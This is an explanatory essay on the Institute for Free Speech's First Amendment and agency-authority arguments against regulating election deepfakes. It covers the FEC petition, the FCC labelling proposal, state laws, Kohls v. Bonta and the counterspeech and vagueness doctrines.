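# The Institute for Free Speech's First Amendment case against regulating election deepfakes

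## The Institute and the federal rules it opposed

The Institute for Free Speech (IFS) is a US nonprofit that opposes legal limits on political speech through lawsuits, research and comments to government agencies. In 2024 it asked two federal agencies to drop proposals on election deepfakes. These are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered with AI or other software, that show a candidate or official saying or doing something that did not happen. IFS's first, narrower objection was that Congress had given neither agency the power to act. It also objected under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

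Bradley Smith, a law professor and former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, founded the Institute for Free Speech in 2005 as the Center for Competitive Politics. It took its present name in 2017. Before it turned to AI, it worked mostly on campaign finance. According to its *Our Mission* page, the Institute was co-counsel in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, which created super PACs, the committees that can raise and spend without limit if they stay independent of candidates. It also organised outside briefs for *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. Since 2015 it has won four suits against laws that force groups to reveal their donors. It takes no government money and gets about five percent of its funding from for-profit corporations.

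Smith is still chairman. David Keating, the founder of SpeechNow.org, became president in 2012. The Institute advertised for a new president in Talent Market's *Senior Level* listings in January 2026. Smith signed one of the 2024 filings with Eric Wang and the other with Gary Lawkowski. The Institute lists Wang and Lawkowski as unpaid senior fellows who practise political law at private firms.

### State laws

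State legislatures have written most of the law on election deepfakes. Disclosure laws allow election deepfakes that carry a required label, while prohibition laws ban certain election deepfakes even if they are labeled. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 had disclosure laws, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas had prohibition laws. The number is still rising. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* separately counted 28 states in total in January.

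Louisiana's June 2026 law requires certain ads that falsely depict a candidate to carry a clear warning about AI. Omitting the warning can bring a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both, if the ad damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters. Maryland's law, in force since June 2026, makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly use a deepfake to produce materially false information with an intent such as influencing a vote. The offense also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, so a fake that only misleads people about a candidate may fall outside the law. Minnesota's ban requires intent to injure the candidate or influence the election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

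Louisiana's law leaves out candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress needs no label there. The two federal proposals would have covered some of these videos.

### The petition to the FEC

On July 13, 2023, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to amend its regulation on "fraudulent misrepresentation". The amended rule would have applied the existing ban to deliberately false AI content that candidates or their agents use against other candidates, unless the content carried a clear and conspicuous label. In practice this would have worked like a very limited disclosure law, because the statute behind it binds only candidates and their employees and agents, not super PACs or anonymous accounts. Public Citizen (2023) conceded this limit in a comment that October, but still thought the rule worth having because campaigns themselves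 had produced many of the fakes seen so far. Its leading example was a set of fake images from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign that showed Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci.

The legal dispute is about one sentence, 52 U.S.C. 30124(a). It forbids a candidate to "fraudulently misrepresent himself", or a committee he controls, as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate or party, on a matter that damages them.

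In its January 2024 comment, the Institute for Free Speech (2024) read 30124(a) as a ban on posing as another campaign. It is illegal for Candidate Smith's campaign to put out an ad that purports to come from Candidate Jones's campaign in order to hurt Jones. If Smith's campaign runs an ad under its own name with a fabricated clip of Jones, it has lied about Jones but has not claimed to be Jones's campaign. The other half of the section, 30124(b), applies to anyone but covers only fraudulent fundraising, and the petition did not ask for a fundraising rule. IFS also complained that the petition never identified which half it relied on, but Public Citizen's October comment had already named paragraph (a).

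Public Citizen's contrary reading rests on the word "for". Someone who puts invented words in a candidate's mouth is, it argued, speaking for that candidate. Voters believe they are hearing Jones when the true speaker is Smith's campaign. To support this, Public Citizen applied four factors that Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, had set out in 2018:

- a misrepresentation about who is speaking
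- no adequate disclosure of the real source
- content that a reasonable person would believe
- an intent to deceive

The second factor is the difficult one, because naming an ad's sponsor normally defeats a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. Public Citizen replied that viewers who see a sponsor line learn who distributed the clip but still believe that Jones really said the words in it, and that only a label identifying the clip as fake would clear up the confusion.

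IFS has the stronger argument on the text. The offender must misrepresent *himself* as acting for the rival, and a campaign that posts a fake under its own name does not obviously do that. The FEC's past decisions also support IFS's reading. Sean Cooksey, then the agency's Republican chairman, reviewed them in September 2024 in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. In 1993 the FEC found no violation in a satirical mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate, because the mailer named its real source. But it found reason to believe that a California campaign had broken the law in 2000. That campaign had attacked its Democratic opponent in a letter on Orange County Democrats letterhead and had named the true sender only in very small print on the envelope's back flap.

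Even on IFS's reading, the statute covers some deepfakes. If Smith's campaign paid for an unsigned phone call in a clone of Jones's voice, it would be posing as Jones, much as in IFS's own example. The dispute is over fakes that campaigns publish under their own names, like the DeSantis images.

Cooksey also cited several pending bills in Congress that would have banned deceptive AI content in campaigns or required the FEC to write rules on it. He took them as evidence that the agency did not already have that power. This argument seems weaker, because two of the bills applied to any person, and their sponsors may just have wanted to reach the outside groups that 30124(a) does not cover.

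### Defamation as the alternative

IFS argued that damaging fakes belong under defamation law, which courts apply and the FEC has no authority over. A statement is defamatory if it is false and tends to lower a person's standing in the community or deter others from dealing with that person. IFS pointed out that fabricated images can qualify, citing a 2014 federal case from Virginia over pictures altered in Photoshop. It said that it "does not contend that defamation is protected speech", whether or not AI is used.

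Candidates who sue must meet the demanding test that has applied to public figures since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). They must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. IFS noted that knowingly false AI depictions of candidates may still meet this standard. That seems right, and if anything understated, because the test protects speakers who make honest mistakes, and a person who fabricates a video can hardly claim to have made one. A suit against a supporter who shares the video believing it is real is much less likely to succeed. IFS admitted that there was little case law yet on AI-generated content, and none that settled how courts would treat fakes of candidates.

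Defamation law also doesn't cover some of the fakes that worry people most. Shortly before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. IFS cited the calls to ask how the FEC could decide whether they were "damaging" to Biden, who was not on the ballot and whose party had not sanctioned the primary. But the example also weakens IFS's own argument, because if the calls did not clearly damage Biden, he had no clear defamation claim, and the voters they misled had none at all.

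Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state legislation also warns that a fake could come out days or hours before an election, with no chance to debunk it. IFS's comment cites two defamation suits by candidates as examples of the proper remedy. The Nebraska Supreme Court sent one back to a lower court in January 2024, and the other ended in a $150,000 settlement, reported in August 2009. Neither date is near a general election, and although money may compensate a candidate for a damaged reputation, it does not change the election result.

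IFS described a faster first step, which is to send a cease-and-desist letter to the ad's sponsor and the stations carrying it. Its later filing, *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* (Smith, 2024), undercut this in September 2024 by stressing that federal law gives broadcasters no power to censor candidates' ads, even false ones. Under this rule, a station that receives a letter about a rival candidate's ad has to keep running it, and the FEC petition concerned only ads by rival candidates and their agents. The letter is more useful against an outside group's ad, which this rule does not protect.

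The FEC probably would not have been quicker than a court, though. The commissioners' statement of reasons in the Orange County case is dated April 2004, more than three years after the election. An FEC rule would have helped mainly by persuading campaigns in advance to label the fake or drop it. The threat of a defamation suit has some of the same effect, but a written rule with a known way to comply probably deters more.

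### The FCC's labelling proposal

While the petition was pending, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, took up the subject too. In July 2024 it voted 3–2 along party lines to propose labels for political ads with AI-generated content. The vote came nearly two months after Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel announced the plan, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*.

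According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the proposal would have required radio and television stations to ask each political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have had to air a disclosure immediately before or during the ad and record the use of AI in its political file, the public record of political ad purchases. The proposal covered issue ads as well as candidates' ads, and extended to cable operators and satellite providers. The National Law Review noted that it did not ban anything.

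Smith's case against the FCC's authority starts from the principle that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. Congress has required sponsors of political ads to say who paid, and candidates to say on air that they approve the message. It has also listed what a station's political file must contain. None of these provisions mentions AI, and under an old rule of interpretation, listing some requirements in a law implies that others are excluded.

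The FCC relied on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules "necessary to carry out" the Act. Smith answered that a rule made under this section must carry out some other provision, and that none concerns AI. The FCC had also cited the sections that require it to grant licences in the public interest, but Smith replied that policing the accuracy of political ads cannot be part of that interest because the Act forbids stations to censor candidates. He added that Congress had given civil enforcement of the campaign disclaimer rules exclusively to the FEC.

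The point about section 303(r) is the strongest of these, because it requires the FCC to identify a specific legal basis for its rule. The inference from silence is weaker. Congress added the spoken approval statements in 2002, long before anyone could generate a convincing fake candidate on a laptop, so its silence then is poor evidence that it decided against labels. The ban on censorship does not settle the matter either, since stations would have asked a question and aired a notice without judging whether an ad was true or refusing to run it. The FEC's exclusive role covers the campaign finance statute, and the FCC was claiming power under a different one.

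The FCC would still have had a hard time in court. In June 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had voted against the proposal, cited that decision in October, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024). Smith compared the FCC's use of its authority over ad sponsorship to the Federal Reserve regulating political ads because people buy them with money. The comparison is unfair because the FCC does regulate broadcast advertising. But FIRE, another free speech group, agreed with IFS and told the agency that it lacked the power.

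Even if IFS was right about both agencies, its argument does not apply to the states. A state legislature does not need a grant of power from Congress to pass a deepfake law, so IFS's case against the 31 states' laws has to rest on the First Amendment. IFS said in both filings that the decision belonged to Congress, so its case against any future federal statute would have to rest on the First Amendment too.

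### How the two proceedings ended

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the petition and voted on September 19, 2024, not to begin a rulemaking. IFS wanted that outcome, but the FEC's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), gives a different reason from the one IFS had urged. It says the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud carried out with AI, so the agency would apply it case by case. The claim that the FEC lacked authority appears in Cooksey's separate statement, which quotes IFS's comment on defamation.

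The FEC also adopted an interpretive rule, a form of guidance that does not bind the public. The rule confirms that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* points out that it does not settle whether a false depiction of an opponent counts as fraudulent misrepresentation. That was the question Public Citizen had asked. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the statute had limits. She thought the agency could still have explained how to identify a violation and what part disclaimers play, and that it could have done this before the November election if it had moved faster.

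The FCC proposal seems to have lapsed without a formal decision, as no final rule or withdrawal order has come to light. In October 2024 Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, introduced a bill to block it. Carr became chairman the following January, and Multifamily Dive reported that the agency cleared all the Biden-era items then circulating among the commissioners. That step probably did not affect the AI proposal, which the commissioners had already voted on and released. But Carr had opposed it from the start. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) called it an eleventh-hour control on political speech that echoed a Democratic National Committee effort. By August 2025 he was removing broadcast rules he considered outdated, as *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2025) shows, so he is unlikely to revive the AI proposal.

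## False political speech, strict scrutiny and counterspeech

Opponents of the state laws argue that the First Amendment protects even false political speech. The argument has five steps:

1. Speech does not lose its protection just because it is false.
2. A law against election deepfakes restricts speech because of its content.
3. Such a law must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which means the state has to prove that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.
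4. Counterspeech, or answering false speech with true speech, protects voters and restricts less.
5. The law is therefore not narrowly tailored, and it fails.

IFS's First Amendment objections in its 2024 filings mainly concern vague wording and the burden of disclaimers. No known IFS document sets out all five steps, and its concession on defamation fits only the first. Other groups have made the argument in full. The longest version is in the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, in a challenge to a California law. FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) supports the same side.

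### The lie about the medal

The first step comes from *United States v. Alvarez*. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and had won the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely, even if the speaker gained nothing by it. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three, but the six justices in the majority did not agree on a reason.

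Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four, which refused to treat false statements as an unprotected class. The First Amendment leaves some false speech unprotected, and Loewenstein (2024) lists defamation, fraud and the impersonation of government officials. But these usually involve more than falsity, such as an injury to someone or a gain for the liar. Kennedy applied "exacting" scrutiny, which is close to strict scrutiny, and required a direct causal link between the restriction and the harm. He found the government had not shown why counterspeech would fail. People had ridiculed Alvarez once the truth came out, and the government could publish a database of real medal winners.

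Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, supplied the other two votes on narrower grounds. He thought lies about easily verifiable facts deserved less protection, so he used an intermediate test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits and asks whether a less burdensome law would do about as well. The Act still failed this test because it covered harmless boasts and Congress could have required proof of a specific harm. Breyer wrote that campaign lies are more likely to change what people do, but prosecuting them is more dangerous because a prosecution can change an election result.

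Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, saw no value in lies about medals, but even he accepted that punishing false statements about history, religion and other matters of public concern would put true speech at risk.

When no Supreme Court opinion has five votes, lower courts normally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, which in *Alvarez* is arguably Breyer's. Under his test, a state would need to show that its law strikes a reasonable balance, not that it is the least restrictive option available, so a carefully limited deepfake law would have a much better chance of being upheld.

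### Campaign lies after *Alvarez*

Lower courts have mostly declined to apply that easier test to state limits on election speech. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to spread knowingly or recklessly false claims about ballot questions. It reasoned that *Alvarez* had not concerned political speech, which still required strict scrutiny. Massachusetts's highest court struck down a similar law in 2015 under the state constitution. As Alliance Defending Freedom notes, the Massachusetts judges called it "remarkable" to suggest that elections give the government more room to restrict speech.

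The Ohio case, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, shows a practical problem with these laws. An anti-abortion group wanted to put up billboards saying that Congressman Steven Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion, based on his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit struck down the Ohio law, partly because the commission might not finish a case before the election and had no way to screen out frivolous complaints at the start. A candidate could use even a meritless complaint to tie up an opponent for the last weeks of a campaign.

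According to Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI*, the courts in all three states accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest but ruled that counterspeech would serve that interest while restricting speech less. A scholar quoted in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes* expected challengers to use these rulings against deepfake laws. *The Right to Lie with AI* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) likewise found that *Alvarez* gives false political speech strong protection.

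But none of the three laws was about fabricated recordings. The Ohio dispute was over whether a vote for a health care bill amounts to a vote for abortion funding, which people can argue about indefinitely. Whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording usually has a definite answer. So the campaign-lie cases are good authority for strict scrutiny, but weaker authority for the idea that every deepfake law would put officials in charge of deciding what is true in politics.

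### *Kohls v. Bonta*

The first major test began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video that day, and it passed 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said it should be illegal and signed two deepfake bills on September 17. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, says on its case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), that he sued within minutes.

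One of the bills, AB 2839, mainly prohibited people from distributing deceptive election content if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025), the ban applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after. Satire was allowed if it carried a label.

Judge John Mendez blocked enforcement with a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. He compared online videos and posts to "the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of today". He found the law too loosely tailored and also objected to the speech it compelled, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) later recalled. California did not appeal. The Babylon Bee, a satire site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who wanted to share such content, then joined the case. On August 29,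 2025, Mendez gave all three plaintiffs final judgment.

California won part of the argument. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez held that the state had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes to protect free and fair elections. The state had pointed to the Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, according to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. Mendez also wrote that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", in a passage that The Washington Times (2025) quoted. He ruled against the state on tailoring, for several reasons:

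- The law covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and did not require that anyone had relied on it or suffered an injury. For this reason it did not count as a law against fraud.
- It let people sue even if the fake had not injured them.
- It banned fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed flattering ones, which made it discriminate by viewpoint.
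- Fact-checking, counterspeech and existing claims such as defamation were less restrictive, but the state had gone straight to what Mendez called "complete censorship".

A legislature could fix the first two problems by requiring proof of actual harm and letting only the person depicted sue. It could fix the third by covering flattering fakes as well, although the law would then restrict even more speech. No redrafting can remove the last objection, because if counterspeech is always an adequate alternative, no prohibition can pass strict scrutiny.

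Mendez's judgment does not bind other courts, but AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* describes how a federal judge in Hawaii reached the same result in January 2026. That judge also accepted the state's interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

### The appeal

California never appealed the AB 2839 ruling. The Ninth Circuit appeal, No. 25-6138, concerns the other bill, AB 2655, which requires large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after users report it. X and the video site Rumble challenged it along with Kohls and the other content creators.

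Mendez struck down AB 2655 on August 5, 2025, under Section 230 rather than the First Amendment. Section 230 is the federal statute that protects platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) confirms that he did not decide the constitutional claims. California appealed in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs answered in March. No argument date or decision has come to light since.

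Alliance Defending Freedom asks the appeals court to rule on the First Amendment as well, and X Corp. joins that request without arguing the point. The judges could instead uphold the ruling on Section 230 grounds alone, without addressing false speech. If they vacate the ruling, California's promise not to enforce the law against platforms would end, which would revive the content creators' constitutional claims.

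If the court reaches the First Amendment, it may have little to decide on the second and third steps, because California conceded in the trial court that AB 2655 regulates content and must pass strict scrutiny. The parties would still dispute whether the state has a compelling interest and whether counterspeech is good enough. On the state's interest, the plaintiffs want more than Mendez gave them in the AB 2839 case. They say the interest is speculative because California never identified a voter whom a deepfake had deceived.

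### How good is the evidence for counterspeech?

The plaintiffs' main witness on counterspeech was John Ayers, an expert they retained. He called it a "powerful response" to misinformation and gave examples such as user comments, disclaimers by the person posting, and Community Notes. Community Notes are user-written corrections on X that appear under a post once contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated them helpful. Ayers said that corrections change how people engage with a post and how they debate across a platform. He also warned that removing content can backfire by making it more attractive and denying people the chance to see it debunked.

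The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, defended AB 2839 in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), arguing that remedies such as counterspeech are insufficient. Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) records another brief in the law's defence.

Ayers's evidence supports a narrower claim than the plaintiffs need. A note can change how people treat a post without reaching everyone who has already seen it, and the people it misses may vote before they learn the truth. The plaintiffs add that most of the examples California cited had either drawn counterspeech already or probably fell outside AB 2655. That offers limited reassurance, because fakes cited in court papers tend to be well known and so attract fact-checkers. A cloned voice in a phone call to voters in a county race, for example, has no comment section where others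 can post a correction.

The plaintiffs' second expert, Christopher Lucas, helps them more. He testified that studies find small or statistically insignificant effects from deepfakes when compared with false text. California's own expert conceded that researchers have not done enough work on how deepfakes affect voters' trust. FIRE and TechFreedom cite a 2024 review of 78 election deepfakes by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". This evidence weakens the case for singling out deepfakes, but it does not show that deepfakes fool few people, since false text can fool many. The studies in the court record predate mid-2025, and the tools for making fakes have since improved.

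California's expert and Lucas agreed that better media literacy makes people more likely to spot political deepfakes, but the expert objected that teaching it would be expensive. That objection is weak under strict scrutiny, because a state cannot restrict speech just to save money.

The state probably loses on this point because it has the burden of proving that the alternatives would fail, and there is little research either way. Step four is therefore stronger as a legal argument than as a claim about voters, and good evidence that corrections usually come too late would weaken it.

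### The night before the vote

Suppose that at 9 p.m. the night before an election, someone posts a realistic fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery, and the candidate denies it an hour later. Many voters will hear the recording but not the denial, and some who hear both will not know which to believe.

Counterspeech is weakest on the night before a vote, when there may not be time to expose a falsehood. The case law leaves room for this problem. The classic statement of the counterspeech doctrine is Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion in *Whitney v. California*, which FIRE and TechFreedom cite. Brandeis preferred more speech to enforced silence "if there be time" to expose the falsehood.

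California's laws, however, were poorly suited to this case. AB 2839 began 120 days before an election, and Kohls posted his video 102 days before the 2024 vote, which left more than three months to answer it. AB 2655 gives platforms 36 hours to respond to a report and 72 hours to remove the content, so a platform could comply and still leave the bribery recording up until after the polls closed. A court could act faster by issuing an emergency order, but that would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before a full hearing, which courts treat with particular suspicion. A judge with only a few hours might also suppress a genuine recording that the candidate falsely calls fake.

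A law can still deter people by threatening a penalty after the election. That might work on a campaign or a paid consultant, but probably not on an anonymous account abroad. A law that covered only the last few days before the vote, applied only to people who knew the recording was fabricated, and imposed penalties only afterwards would meet the counterspeech objection better than AB 2839 did. No court in these cases has ruled on such a law. The Supreme Court has allowed narrow limits on speech close to the vote. In 1992 it upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, with a plurality applying strict scrutiny. But that ban covered all campaigning in a small area, so nobody had to decide what was true.

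### Fabricated recordings and lies about voting

Defenders of deepfake laws can also attack the first step by arguing that a fabricated recording differs from an ordinary lie. If Smith says that Jones took a bribe, listeners know the claim comes from a rival and can discount it, but if Smith releases a fake recording of Jones confessing, they think they are hearing the evidence for themselves. Such a recording looks more like impersonation than ordinary campaign exaggeration, and the *Alvarez* plurality did not disturb laws against impersonating officials.

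The fact at issue is also easier to establish, at least for the person who made the recording, because they know Jones never said the words. Breyer's milder test was for easily verifiable facts of this kind. But Rumble's reviewers would have to find out what any of at least 866 California candidates and a very large number of elected officials had said. The plaintiffs' complaint about impossible fact-finding is therefore convincing against AB 2655 but much less so against a law aimed only at people who make fakes.

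One good reply is Lucas's evidence, which suggests that people do not find deepfakes much more credible than other false content. Another is that a fabricated recording can carry a true message. FIRE and TechFreedom object that AB 2655 restricts even true speech about candidates. They cite a March 2026 attack ad in which Senate Republicans used a deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico to present his own words. A fake recording still seems different from a spoken lie, but that difference justifies a law against deceiving people about what a candidate said, not a law against every realistic imitation.

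Lies about when or how to vote are easier to restrict because officials can check a polling date without taking a side in the campaign, and a person who turns up a day late loses the chance to vote. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. The remark was not part of the holding, but it strongly suggests that the Court would uphold such a ban. Alliance Defending Freedom itself lists California's existing laws on false election information among the less restrictive alternatives to AB 2655.

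Legislators have found it hard to limit election deepfake bills to the voting process. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* describes a Massachusetts bill that dealt mainly with the voting process but also covered false endorsements. R Street thought a bill limited to the voting process would have been a meaningful improvement.

Such a law might have covered the Biden robocalls, which told New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November, though a caller could argue that this was bad advice rather than a false statement about the rules. It would not cover the fake bribery confession, because that recording misleads voters about the candidate rather than about how to vote.

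## Vague standards, broad definitions and the parody exemption

A government that may lawfully punish some election deepfakes still has to specify which ones. IFS argued in both of its 2024 filings that the federal proposals didn't. Unlike its argument about agency powers, this objection can also apply to state laws.

A law is vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Cautious speakers then keep quiet, and officials can choose whom to punish. A law is overbroad if it covers a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully restrict. A ban on all altered photographs of candidates would be clear but overbroad, because it would cover a brightened portrait. A ban on "unfair" deepfakes would be vague even if prosecutors rarely used it. Clearer wording can fix vagueness, but fixing overbreadth requires narrowing the law to cover less speech.

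One awkward example is rarely enough to strike down a law as vague or overbroad. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), someone who challenges a whole statute must show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) stressed in defending a separate law on AI-generated nude images. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact the government has to prove, not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to prove.

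### Content "damaging" to a candidate

The statute that Public Citizen asked the FEC to apply covers only misrepresentation that is "damaging" to another candidate or party. In its comment to the FEC, IFS accepted that the word currently causes limited problems, because the speaker must also pose as the rival. The FEC had decided its past cases on the basis of that impersonation and had not examined whether the message did any damage. IFS argued that "damaging" would be too subjective to enforce if the FEC applied it to fakes that campaigns published under their own names, as the petition requested.

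IFS relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned a limit on spending "relative to" a candidate. To avoid vagueness, the Court read the limit as covering only messages that expressly urge a vote for or against someone. Otherwise, whether the limit applied would have depended on "the varied understanding" of a speaker's listeners. *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007) concerned an anti-abortion group's ads about Senate filibusters. Chief Justice John Roberts's controlling opinion refused to classify the ads by the group's intent or by their effect on voters.

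Both decisions help IFS, but less than it suggests. Instead of intent and effect, Roberts considered whether an ad could reasonably be interpreted as anything other than an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. So he did not object to judging speech by how a reasonable person would understand it. Neither case involved fabricated recordings. A campaign that invents a clip of its opponent knows it has done so, whereas a group running an ad about filibusters may not know whether officials will treat it as a campaign ad.

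IFS also called "damaging" vaguer than an existing campaign finance standard, which covers speech that promotes, supports, attacks or opposes a candidate. IFS presumed that speech must do this explicitly to meet the standard, whereas a picture can damage a candidate without using words. The comparison partly undercuts IFS's argument, because the Supreme Court upheld those four verbs against a vagueness challenge in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the case IFS cited.

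IFS then considered what counts as damage in recent examples, including the DeSantis campaign's fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. It argued that the images attacked nobody in words, so any damage depended on the viewer. This is true, because a Republican angry about pandemic restrictions might hold the hug against Trump, while an admirer of Fauci might not. But the petition's test was whether the campaign deliberately intended to damage its opponent, and a campaign posting such images of its main rival almost certainly did.

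The second example was a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, and answered voters' questions about his positions. We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Phillips, had released it. IFS asked whether the chatbot would become "damaging" if it misstated his views, or if his campaign simply found it unhelpful. The question has little force against the petition, which concerned candidates and their agents and required a deliberate attempt to do harm, though it is a good one for a law that applies to everybody.

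The New Hampshire robocalls, IFS's hardest example, are an easier case than it suggests. The calls impersonated Biden, and IFS says that impersonation limits the problem with the word "damaging". The harm is also easy to identify, because supporters were running a write-in campaign for Biden and each one who obeyed the call deprived him of a vote. His campaign manager celebrated when he won.

The harder question in January 2024 was whether a rival campaign had placed the calls. Still, damage to the candidate is a poor measure of what was wrong with the calls, because they misled voters. A law against impersonating a candidate to mislead voters would not need the word "damaging."

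### "Generated using computational technology"

The FCC's proposal had a different defect. It defined AI-generated content as material "generated using computational technology or other machine-based system" that depicts a person, an event or a situation. Smith argued that this naturally covers anything made or edited in part on a computer, which means almost every modern political ad. He asked whether a campaign would need a label if it

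- darkened or blurred the background of a real photograph
- used a filter to remove a candidate's wrinkles or grey hair
- made an obvious computer-generated joke about a politician

Smith argued that if the FCC applied the definition literally, nearly every ad would carry the label, and viewers would learn nothing about which ones contained deepfakes. If the FCC applied it more narrowly, he argued, speakers could not tell from the text which ads needed a label. He quoted *Citizens United*, which said that the First Amendment does not permit laws that force people to hire a campaign finance lawyer before they speak.

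This is IFS's most convincing drafting objection. The FCC could have answered that a camera, not a computer, "generates" a photograph that an editor later brightens, but that reading would also exclude a real photograph with one invented figure added, which is the sort of image the rule was meant to cover. The definition did not require the content to be false or believable. Since this was only a proposal, the FCC could have added both requirements before adopting a final rule.

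Smith also objected to the range of ads covered. The proposal defined issue ads as those "relating to any political matter" or to a controversial issue of public importance. It did not define "political matter", although the law on stations' political files uses a similar phrase and gives candidates, federal elections and national legislative issues as examples. Smith pointed out that the FEC and the tax authorities define political activity quite differently, and asked which definition the FCC meant. He also asked whether an ad about a state referendum on abortion would count, and who would decide what is "controversial".

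The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover "controversial issues of public importance," so the agency and broadcasters worked with that phrase for decades. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, partly because it had concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering such issues. That conclusion lends some support to Smith's argument.

### What a reasonable viewer would believe

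Narrower state definitions avoid most of these problems. Hawaii's Act 191 covered an advertisement only if it showed someone saying or doing something they had not said or done, a reasonable viewer or listener would believe it, and it supported or opposed a candidate or ballot question. A wrinkle filter or blurred background does not depict false speech or conduct, so the law would not have covered it. Nor would it have covered an ad about abortion in general, with no candidate or ballot question in it.

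A reasonable-viewer test is probably not vague in itself. Juries apply similar tests in defamation cases, which IFS recommends as the proper remedy for deepfakes, and Roberts's test in *Wisconsin Right to Life* also depends on reasonable interpretation. People will disagree about whether a particular clip would fool a reasonable viewer, but under *Williams*, a standard is not vague just because it is hard to decide whether the facts meet it, as long as it is clear what must be decided.

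Whether a video counts as parody is still an uncomfortable question for satirists, because realistic imitation is often part of the joke. Christopher Kohls labelled his mock Kamala Harris ad a parody, but Senator Amy Klobuchar complained that it broke X's rule against media likely to cause widespread confusion, and fact-checkers rated it as not real. If a senator and a satirist can disagree this much about one video, a cautious person will not want to risk a criminal record by posting a similar one.

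### Why IFS distrusts a parody exemption

To protect satire, Public Citizen's petition proposed exempting fakes whose "purpose and effect is not to deceive voters". Public Citizen reasoned that fraud requires deception, so a joke that neither aims to deceive nor does so is not fraud. IFS replied that Roberts had refused to consider purpose and effect in 2007, and that the FEC had already shown it could not apply such a test reliably.

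One of IFS's two examples involved the musician Robert Ritchie, who performs as Kid Rock. He distributed material that appeared to promote a run for the US Senate but did not register as a candidate, and later said the campaign was a parody meant to sell concert tickets. The FEC's lawyers and one commissioner took the material at face value, but three commissioners voted in 2018 to dismiss the charges.

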